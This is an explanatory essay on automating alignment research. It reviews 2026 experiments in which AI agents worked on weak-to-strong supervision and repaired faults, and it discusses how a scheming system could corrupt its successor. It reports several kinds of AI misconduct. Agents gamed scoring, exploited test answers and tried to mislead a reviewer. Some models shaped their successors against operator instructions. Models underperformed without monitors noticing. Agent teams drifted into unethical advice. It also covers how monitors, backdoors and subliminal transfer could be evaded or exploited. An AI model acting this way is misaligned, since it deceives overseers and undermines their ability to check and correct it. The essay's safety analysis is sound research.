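In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The teacher stands in for human supervisors, and the student for an AI smarter than they are. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion weights and a student about eight times as large. In the main task, the teacher picked the better of two chatbot replies, which it did better than chance but unreliably. The copies of Claude had to find a way to train the student on these flawed judgements so that it became better than the teacher.

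Wen and colleagues measured success as the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. Let $A_w$ be the teacher's accuracy on test questions, $A_s$ the accuracy of the student after training with a given method, and $A^*$ the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_s - A_w}{A^* - A_w}.$$

A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as it would if trained on correct answers scores 1. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct answers would get the student to 80%, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

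Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best one recovered 23% of the gap. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, while a separate server scored their results. They recovered 97% of the gap in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage. They could invent new methods and ask for a score as often as they liked, whereas the researchers tuned existing methods. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring made the test questions more like practice questions, so part of the 97% may come from fitting the methods to those questions.

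Testing the methods on other data is a better check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems. The coding result was still about double the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but lowered performance on coding.

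Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its products. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this method the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment, where others had recovered more than 90%. If Wen and colleagues are right, the best method has not yet been tested with Anthropic's production systems. They suspect that the trial failed because they got too weak a signal from the larger model, but they warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

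The agents also tried to game the scoring. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and stopped using the teacher. On the coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Other agents kept the luckiest of many training runs, or used changes in their score to work out the answers to individual test questions. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. When the researchers limited the number of submissions, the agents budgeted them more carefully and kept gaming the scoring, unless the limit was extremely strict.

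Of the 2026 results, this one comes closest to Arbital's nearest unblocked strategy. All three preconditions for that problem were present: the agents were searching for a high score, the ways to get one were too numerous to list, and nobody had a complete definition of honest research. The damage was small because people checked the methods and disqualified the cheats.

Anthropic says the result doesn't show that AI models are now general-purpose alignment scientists. It chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because the problem has a single objective measure of success. A longer-term reason was that if agents discovered a method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train later agents to judge research that has no clear score.

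### Repairing known faults

Other agents have worked directly on patches. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automated most of what developers do after they find a fault. Its agent starts from one example of bad behaviour and guesses which other requests might provoke it. It then writes harmful requests and similar harmless ones, trains the model on a mixture of these and ordinary data, and adjusts the mixture until the fault is rare and the model's other abilities are intact.

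Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on three faults, including *sycophancy*, which here means giving in to a user who is wrong. After the repair, a model with seven billion weights failed on only 5.3% of the agent's own test requests, which differed from those in the training data. On an outside benchmark, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. That is a real improvement, but a developer who looked only at the agent's own test would have thought the fault was nearly gone. The repair worked much less well on a second model, Llama 3.1. The agent had to use ordinary examples for 85% of the training data to stop the model from losing its general abilities.

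Anthropic's larger study followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten common faults to repair, one at a time, in open models with two to seven billion weights. The work on each fault went as follows:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods.
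2. Five agents then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked.
3. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code. It rejected any method that used test data, copied the behaviour of a stronger model or differed from the description in the paper.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
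5. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result for the others to see and started again. The agents stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if their scores stopped improving.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the score on all of them. For a benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculated the *headroom closed*, meaning the share of the distance to a perfect score that the training covered:

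$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

Here the baseline is the model's score before the repair. A method's overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions of headroom it closes on the $n$ benchmarks, which is the $n$th root of their product. Uneven results lower this score. If a method closes 80% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline scores zero.

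The table shows how much headroom the best method closed for each fault. Chen and colleagues later tried the repair on a larger model, and the last column gives that model's size relative to the original.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | 2 times |
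| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes about them | 60% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8 times |
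| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% | 2 times |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% | 2 times |

The 96% for reward hacking comes from benchmarks that test whether a model with two billion weights will exploit a known reward or tamper with the rules for grading it. These tests are much simpler than a long coding task, so the score doesn't mean that the agents nearly solved the cheating that leading models still do.

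### Do the repairs generalise?

For each of ten faults, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. In every case, the method that scored best on the benchmarks the agents had also beat the unrepaired model on the hidden one, and the gains carried over to the larger models. The hidden benchmarks varied in difficulty. The one for prompt injection involved a model working with tools, which was quite unlike the others. The one for power seeking consisted of new games from a collection the agents were already using.

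The cleanest test was an audit with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour, because nobody had used it to choose the methods. The repaired models did better on almost every fault, but the gains were sometimes smaller than on the benchmarks. In three-turn conversations, the audit rated the original model 7.5 for deception, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and the repaired model 5.7. That is a little over a quarter of the way to the best score, whereas the same repair went 82% of the way on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking did just as well in the audit. For prompt injection the score improved much more, from 8.7 to 2.1, but a mid-ranked method achieved nearly all of that gain. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for only these two faults and don't draw a firm conclusion, but it looks as if the agents'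 later progress was mostly progress on the benchmarks.

The agents' methods generalised badly when they had only one benchmark to optimise. A team working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the headroom on its own benchmark but only 2% on another it hadn't seen, and on a third the model got worse (−11.9%). Chen and colleagues repeated this test with three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team raised its own score, but on average the winning methods barely changed results on unseen benchmarks. Many of the other methods worked by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

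This fits the imitation tests that Kutasov and colleagues used on blackmail, which improved the test score but not the results of the wider audit. An agent that optimises for a narrow test can, in a few hours, produce a patch that fixes little beyond what the test measures. Using several different tests helps, although someone still has to choose them.

The agents' repairs rarely made other faults worse. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week repairing ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion weights, and another twelve do the same with a 72-billion-weight model. Only two of 567 attempts made one of the ten faults significantly worse. The main side effect was that the models became less helpful. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring attempt scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started refusing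 harmless requests. They had added a check for this in advance because they knew that refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe.

The repairs also somewhat reduced the models' general ability. In the main experiment, scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten faults, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The check meant to reject harmful methods could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points, so it could reliably catch only larger ones. Chen and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that the methods preserve general capability. The later version, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says that they "largely" preserve it.

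None of this shows that the repairs would last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The blackmail patch that taught a model to reason about ethics did survive later training, but it aimed at broad values, whereas many of the agents' methods train a small model for half an hour on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of one fault. Until someone trains one of these models further, we can't know whether the agents removed the faults or only suppressed them for a while.

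### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper about one of the faults. They contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults, and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

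The human researchers could not see how their ideas performed or use the results to improve them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault, and the best of 150 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't regard this as a direct comparison. The headline numbers in Anthropic's summary also exaggerate the difference, because they compare the average of the agents' best methods over several runs, which closed 85% of the headroom on deception, with the average of all the human proposals, which closed 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

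The agents' ideas were often similar to human ones. For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from, those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. These results suggest that the agents' strength was patiently refining published ideas, which may be most of the work of repairing known faults. They are weaker evidence on whether agents could find an entirely new approach, which Yudkowsky and Soares believe alignment requires.

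### A model repairing a slightly stronger one

The plan eventually requires each AI system to align a more capable successor. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair the ten faults in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives its products. Sonnet 5 could only write training data and could not change the training method.

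Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the headroom, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after its full alignment training.

This is the most direct evidence so far for premise 4, that one system's research can align the next, but the test was easy in several ways. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to its 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The 65% also comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, whereas Anthropic's normal training has to deal with far more faults than these ten, all of which people had already identified.

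### Questions without a score

Wen and Chen's experiments all gave the agents a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research without such a score. They asked agents to answer the central questions of two research papers from scratch, and had an author of each paper review the result as if it were a conference submission. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

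One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. This is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents again ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues gave them six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional money for computing.

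The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

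The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to several habits:

- The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five.
- They presented these failed tests as findings. One reviewer called an agent's conclusion "a huge leap", since it had tried a handful of signals and decided that no useful signal existed.
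- They rarely abandoned a bad approach. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and found many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.
- They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own reviews still recommended rejection.
- They ignored explicit instructions, including the limit on the paper's length.

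The agents produced a few small results that interested the reviewers. One result concerned *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it misbehave much more widely. An agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

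The agents in this experiment were also more honest than Wen and colleagues' agents, which had a score to raise and cheated persistently. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents tended to replace exciting claims with dull negative results. This difference fits the pattern in Hacker-Opus, which misbehaved mainly where it could see a grader. An open-ended task gives an agent fewer opportunities to cheat but also less guidance about what to do.

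### What the developers report about themselves

AI companies also make claims about how much their models contribute to the companies' research. These claims are self-reported and cover AI research in general, much of which makes models more capable and has nothing to do with alignment.

In its April 2026 account of the weak-to-strong experiment, Anthropic wrote that leading AI models were now contributing to the development of their successors, but gave no figure for how much they contributed.

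Outsiders have little evidence to check such claims against. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page safety report that accompanied the release.

Still, OpenAI's claim is consistent with the independent evidence, because training a smaller model is largely engineering, and the agents did the engineering well in the experiments.

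### What people still have to do

In all of these Anthropic experiments, people built the benchmarks or chose the audit that replaced them. They also decided which faults mattered and which side effects to check for. This part may be harder for agents than the rest. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examines agents assigned to create benchmarks and finds that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with the ideas. On the paper's own benchmark, current research agents are also not good enough at locating where cheating occurs in a piece of work.

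Faults that nobody has measured are a larger gap. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault has no benchmark because it is new, very rare or too minor in today's models. Claude Mythos 5's recklessness went unmeasured until the summer of 2026 because Anthropic's tests had never included the conditions that revealed it. An agent could probably have helped to repair it afterwards, but the experiments give no reason to think an agent would have known to look for it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that where success has no clear measure, even human experts may fail to notice an agent's mistakes.

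Carlsmith expected empirical alignment research to be much easier to automate than conceptual research. The 2026 results suggest that some empirical research is also hard to automate. Kirgis and colleagues posed two empirical questions and let agents run any experiment they wanted, but the agents failed to decide which experiments would settle the questions. So it may be misleading to define a single capability level, $R_e$, at which AI can do expert empirical work. Agents have reached or passed that level on work with a good metric, but Opus 4.8 was well short of it on work without one.

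An alignment MVP arguably exists for repairing known faults by Leike's 2022 standard, which only required a system that speeds up alignment research. It does not exist by Carlsmith's standard, which requires matching top human experts at the whole job. A developer could easily confuse the two standards because the agents now do the most visible and time-consuming parts of the work.

Chen and colleagues also expect this kind of progress to slow. Their agents could test a method in half an hour, but the more serious faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Each test would then take much longer, while capability research would still get quick, clear feedback. If so, agents will speed up capability research more than alignment research just when alignment becomes harder.

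### Are the automated researchers patched products?

Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, both ordinary commercial models, did the weak-to-strong research and repaired the ten faults. They had the kinds of faults and patches described in the previous section. Opus 4.6 often tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks, and both models sometimes did serious harm in Anthropic's simulations.

They were nevertheless safe enough for this work, which gives some support to premise 2. But Chen and colleagues didn't rely on the patches alone. They kept the hidden benchmarks under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read, had a monitor approve all code before it ran, and had another copy of Opus 4.8 check the records afterwards.

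That check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had only resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten cases they built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. Some did more than one of these things. None of the cheats became a winning method.

These were minor offences, and nothing suggests that the agents were pursuing anything except a better score. But at the same rate, the 10,000 tasks a day that Clymer imagines would include about 240 attempts to cheat, about 50 of them attempts to deceive a reviewer. The rate counts only the attempts that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

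## Could a misaligned research system pass its faults to its successors?

The cheating that Chen and colleagues caught spoiled single experiments, but a system that helps build its successor could do more lasting damage. Suppose patches have hidden a fault in a research system without removing it, and developers ask the system to design the next model's training and tests. The next model may then have the same fault and be more able to act on it, and the tests may not reveal it. In that case, patching would have let the fault persist until people could no longer correct it.

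### How a hidden fault could spread

In the worst case, the research system is scheming. It can corrupt its successor only if it has a hidden aim, gets an opportunity to act on it, and escapes notice.

Nobody has shown that a released model has a hidden aim of this kind, but researchers have tested models trained to have a strong sense of who they are. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes variants that identify with different things, such as their weights, their model family or their goal. In one scenario, each variant decided how much of its successor's training data should teach each of these identities. Variants raised their own identity's share to half of the data in 67% to 88% of responses, depending on the variant. In another scenario, variants whose identity the successor could carry made the successor a continuation of themselves about half the time, although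 the operator had told them not to. Models without the special training handed the successor over to the operator in 96% of cases. In these tests, the problem was common only in models whose training had given them a motive.

Developers already give AI systems opportunities to pass faults to their successors. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, wrote the training data used to repair an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Once developers hand alignment research over to AI, a system might also grade its successor's answers, choose the successor's tests and write the report on the results.

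A schemer could fairly easily make its successor worse, but making it loyal is itself an alignment problem and would take skill as well as access. In *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how superintelligence might arrive, a misaligned system called Agent-4 has to work out "how to make Agent-5 aligned to Agent-4". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) quotes the passage alongside a test question that asks a model whether it would give its successor the developers' goals or the model's own. If alignment is as hard as critics think, Agent-4 could fail too, and its successor could end up with aims that neither Agent-4 nor any human chose. That risk might discourage a cautious schemer from building a successor at all, but it wouldn't make the successor safe for people.

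Avoiding detection may be the easiest part of passing a fault to a successor. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that its models could deliberately underperform in machine-learning research without simple AI monitors detecting it. A system that designs both the training and the tests can also leave out the test that would expose the fault. Developers can prevent this by having people or an unrelated model design the tests, but they would lose some of the speed that made automation attractive.

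### Carlsmith's three answers

Scheming makes research harder to check than ordinary dishonesty does. A model that cheats for a reward will also cheat in a test that rewards cheating, so developers can catch it this way, but a schemer can pass up the reward to avoid being caught. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that a schemer can also design its sabotage to stay hidden long after the task ends. The normal checks in physics and biology have rarely been tested against scientists who wanted the research to fail.

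The most hopeful of Carlsmith's three answers is that the first capable research systems may not scheme. Scheming requires long-term goals and a good understanding of one's own situation. Carlsmith doubts that every research system needs that understanding, since an AI that experiments on the internal workings of models may not need to know much about the company that runs it.

A research system could plausibly run individual experiments without knowing much about how developers oversee models or thinking far ahead, but it is less likely to be able to build a successor that way. To design another model's training, it has to know how developers train, test and monitor models, which is much of what a scheming model would want to know. It also has to think about how the successor will behave long after training ends.

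If scheming arises, developers might detect or prevent it, partly by using AI to run the experiments. People can compare the results of that research with other evidence before a hand-off, but afterwards the methods for detecting schemers would come from the systems being checked.

The remaining possibility is to get useful work from AI systems that are scheming. Carlsmith sets three conditions for this. Developers must be able to confirm that the work is as good as a top expert's and free of sabotage. They must be able to stop the systems from withholding their best work. And they must close off the systems' other dangerous options, such as escaping or manipulating staff.

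Carlsmith regards this as a dangerous last resort. If developers do try it, he wants them to do so only temporarily, to get enough alignment research to rule out scheming in later systems. He is more hopeful about empirical than conceptual work here, because developers who couldn't trust the system would have to judge its work entirely on its merits.

By this standard, a successor is one of the worst things to ask a schemer for. People can check a proof line by line and repeat an experiment, but a trained model contains too many numbers for anyone to read in full, and it may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Carlsmith's reasoning supports asking a suspected schemer for experiments that help people understand models much more than it supports letting the schemer build a successor.

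### Clymer's argument by induction

Clymer considers a more favourable case, in which the first system is trustworthy, and asks whether safety will last as each system builds the next.

His argument works like a proof by induction. Let $K_n$ be the claim that, at step $n$, the AI agents preserve their safety at least as well as they would if human overseers had stayed involved. The argument needs

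$$K_0 \quad\text{and}\quad K_n \Rightarrow K_{n+1} \text{ for every } n.$$

If both hold, $K_n$ holds at every step until the work is finished.

For $K_0$, Clymer assumes that the agents start out behaving as safely as human researchers and that their failures aren't too correlated. Part of behaving safely is trying to stay safe, so the agents would question each other, use tools to read each other's internal states, and devise harder tests as the work became more complex.

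Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl to explain why each step should lead to the next. Each new task or more capable model nudges the ball. If the nudge is small, the ball rolls back as the agents find and repair whatever the change has broken, so errors needn't accumulate. A large nudge could knock it out of the bowl. Clymer says he doesn't know whether alignment works like this.

The inductive step is the weakest part of the argument. $K_n$ describes how well the agents look after themselves at one level of capability. It doesn't guarantee that the same habits and tools will work at the next, where the successor may have new kinds of faults or hide old ones better. Clymer pictures a ball moving in a bowl that keeps its shape, but Vaniver's comparison with computer security suggests that each new capability could change the shape of the bowl.

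Clymer argues in defence that human overseers would face the same difficulty. But $K_n$ only compares the two kinds of oversight, so it could be true at every step even if both were failing.

The induction also preserves whatever it starts with. A first system that tried to protect a hidden aim would also examine its successors, test them for drift and repair what had changed, but it would be protecting the wrong aim. Only $K_0$ rules this out. To establish $K_0$, developers have to show that the agents aren't faking good behaviour, which is the hard part of Clymer's trust condition.

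Clymer's second line of defence doesn't assume the agents have good intentions. They could monitor each other in a setup where several would have to misbehave at almost the same time to cause harm. If one stopped doing its job, the others would notice and raise the alarm. He compares this to a hated dictator who stays in power because his opponents can't coordinate, such as Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ruled Romania for nearly a decade after he became widely despised.

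The agents would also keep testing whether their safeguards still worked. Each successful test would show that the safeguards were strong enough to ensure the next test was honest, and developers would stop the work if a test failed. This is another induction, and it has a similar weak point. Copies of one model might predict each other well enough to coordinate without exchanging messages. Clymer agrees that the arrangement is fragile and wants it only as an extra layer of protection.

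### Passing on a fault by accident

A model can also pass on a fault that nobody intended it to. Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, which is called *distillation*. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example. A model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. A short summary by Anthropic mentions a more worrying result from the same research, that training on *aligned* reasoning written by a misaligned model can make the student misaligned.

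Animal preferences are simple, and a one-line instruction can produce them. Dubiński and colleagues tested traits closer to the faults people worry about. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. This is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. They then trained the students on number sequences with no names or French. Averaged over three runs, the students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none of the others.

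In another experiment, the teacher played chess against a computer program that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The researchers had altered the teacher's internal activity so that it nearly always cheated. Students trained on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. When the teacher had no alteration or a random one, its students tried to cheat in no more than 7.3% of games.

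These experiments show that transfer is possible, but not how often it would happen in practice. In the chess experiment and the main French experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the numbers alone. The French backdoor also passed through the numbers alone, but only with 50 times as much data, and the effect peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training. Dubiński and colleagues don't claim that transfer would matter in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

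In the original work, transfer failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same failure when they tried to transfer letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model. The student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher lacked the skill. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a direction in its internal activity that pushes its behaviour towards the teacher's. This works mainly if the two models started from the same weights.

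The limit now looks less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained teachers to prefer a particular animal and varied what teacher and student had in common. When both came from the same small Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student in 97% of runs. When their starting weights and the order of their training data both differed, this happened in 19% of runs, still far more than chance. But the typical gain in those runs was less than one percentage point, compared with 35 points for the same model. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of only numbers, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A shared base makes transfer much stronger when the student sees only numbers, but transfer doesn't require one.

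Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small add-on to the weights. It also usually vanished when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after retraining all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million weights. The effect seems to be real but sensitive to details that developers don't normally control for this purpose.

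The worst arrangement would be for each research system to write the training data for a further-trained version of itself, because the two would share a base model. Reading the data wouldn't be an adequate check. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment passed to students even after another AI had filtered out the misaligned answers, although the students misbehaved less than their teachers. Having an unrelated model write the data would probably help more than better filters.

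### Trustworthy agents in less trustworthy groups

Clymer's induction is about a population of agents, since thousands of copies would do the work together. Even if each copy behaves well alone, the group may not. Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), using 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, AI consultants advised a fictional client in situations based on cases that US regulators had brought against companies. In the other two, a team wrote software, such as a news recommender that gets more views if it recommends false articles.

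Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents achieved more for the business than a single Opus 4.1 agent, but behaved less ethically. The largest gaps were in the consulting tasks. In one example from Shen and colleagues, a bank wanted to make more money from loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because this would be predatory lending, and suggested a financial health programme instead. Its answer scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in poor areas, offering them loans that refinanced automatically, and minimising attention from regulators. The team's answer scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

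An AI graded the consulting proposals on how well they followed principles from Claude's constitution. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, with average scores of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics scores, but about 78% of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals.

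The records of the agents' work suggest two causes. Managers divided each task into parts, and ethical limits that weren't written into a part tended to disappear. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the proposal as a whole. Agents that objected had little effect, because the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer had written a balanced method for ranking news articles, but approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

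This is a difficulty for any plan that relies on agents to correct each other. The agents had no hidden aim, and some noticed the problem, but the group still went ahead. A research organisation of AI agents could divide up the work of building a successor in the same way, and no one would be responsible for asking whether the result was safe.

However, training individual agents better sometimes fixed the group's behavior. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a task about treating hospital patients, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. The two OpenAI models in the study had no consistent gap. None of the tasks involved alignment research or a successor, so the study shows mainly that developers have to test the group as well as its members.

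### The arithmetic of a long chain

Small risks can add up over many generations, but how far they add up depends on how the risk changes along the way. Let $f_i$ be the chance that generation $i$ goes wrong, given that every earlier one was sound. A generation might go wrong through a hidden aim, an inherited fault or an honest mistake that nobody noticed. If one failure ruins everything after it, the chance that the chain is still sound after $n$ generations is

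$$S_n = (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n).$$

The table works this out for three invented patterns, as an illustration.

| Chance that a generation goes wrong | Still sound after 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% at first, halving each time | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| 2% at first, doubling each time | 87% | 49% | 0% |

If the risk is the same in every generation, the chance of success keeps falling and reaches about 36% after twenty generations. If the risk halves each generation, the chance of success levels off near 81%. It can't fall below 80% because the individual risks of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to only 20%. If the risk doubles each generation, the fifth generation has a 32% chance of going wrong, and the seventh is certain to fail because doubling would take the risk past 100%.

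If people caught and repaired half of all failures before the next generation began, a constant 5% risk per generation would fall to 2.5%, and the chance of success after ten generations would rise from 60% to 78%.

The disagreement about inheritance is largely about which pattern of risk is realistic. Clymer's picture of many small steps suggests a constant or falling risk, while Vaniver's objection suggests a risk that doesn't fall much. The risk could rise if more capable systems are also better at hiding their aims. On the adversarial objection, the first generation may be the riskiest. If there is a 10% chance that the first research system is a schemer, careful work by its successors cannot raise the overall chance of success above 90%, because a scheming first system would be directing that work.

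The evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, several known faults became rarer from one release to the next, but people were still in charge of the training. In the subliminal-learning experiments, student models showed the teacher's trait less strongly than the teacher did, so an inherited fault might fade over several generations if nothing reinforced it. By contrast, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that models trained repeatedly on their own outputs to become more capable grew less safe over successive rounds, even though they started from safe answers. The study covered two model families with up to 32 billion weights and offered only a first hypothesis about the cause.

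Developers might not be able to tell which pattern a real chain is following until late. After three generations, the three patterns in the table give chances of success between 83% and 87%, and the doubling pattern, which ends in certain failure, has a slightly higher chance than the other two. Developers would also see only one chain, and it would most likely still be sound at that point whichever pattern it was following.

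## Would anyone notice if the automated research were wrong?

A chain of research systems can fail even if none has a hidden aim. Suppose each system tries to do good work, and people read its results before they build the next one. Both may still miss mistakes in the results. The developers would then deploy a dangerous successor in good faith, because they had checked it.

Bowkis and colleagues, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, have worked out this objection in the most detail. They worry about research that convinces everyone but is wrong. They set aside sabotage by a scheming system, and also the case in which people and AI fail to find a way to align the next system, since everyone would then know that the problem was still open.

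They picture AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the one before. Many copies of Agent $N$ work with human researchers to find out how to align Agent $N+1$. The work ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely Agent $N+1$ is to be scheming, given all the evidence. This assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy Agent $N+1$, which then helps to assess Agent $N+2$. Like Clymer's chain, the plan relies on each increase in capability being small.

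A low estimate is useful only if it is calibrated. If developers gave each of a hundred systems a 1% chance of scheming, about one should turn out to be a schemer. Because the new agent will do research too, developers also have to estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next agent.

People do less as the series goes on. At first they set the targets and put the assessment together, while agents raise scores, build test environments and monitor other models. Later the agents invent the metrics and research methods, and write more and more of the assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at that stage to that of a funding body judging the results of its grants.

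### Tasks that people can't mark

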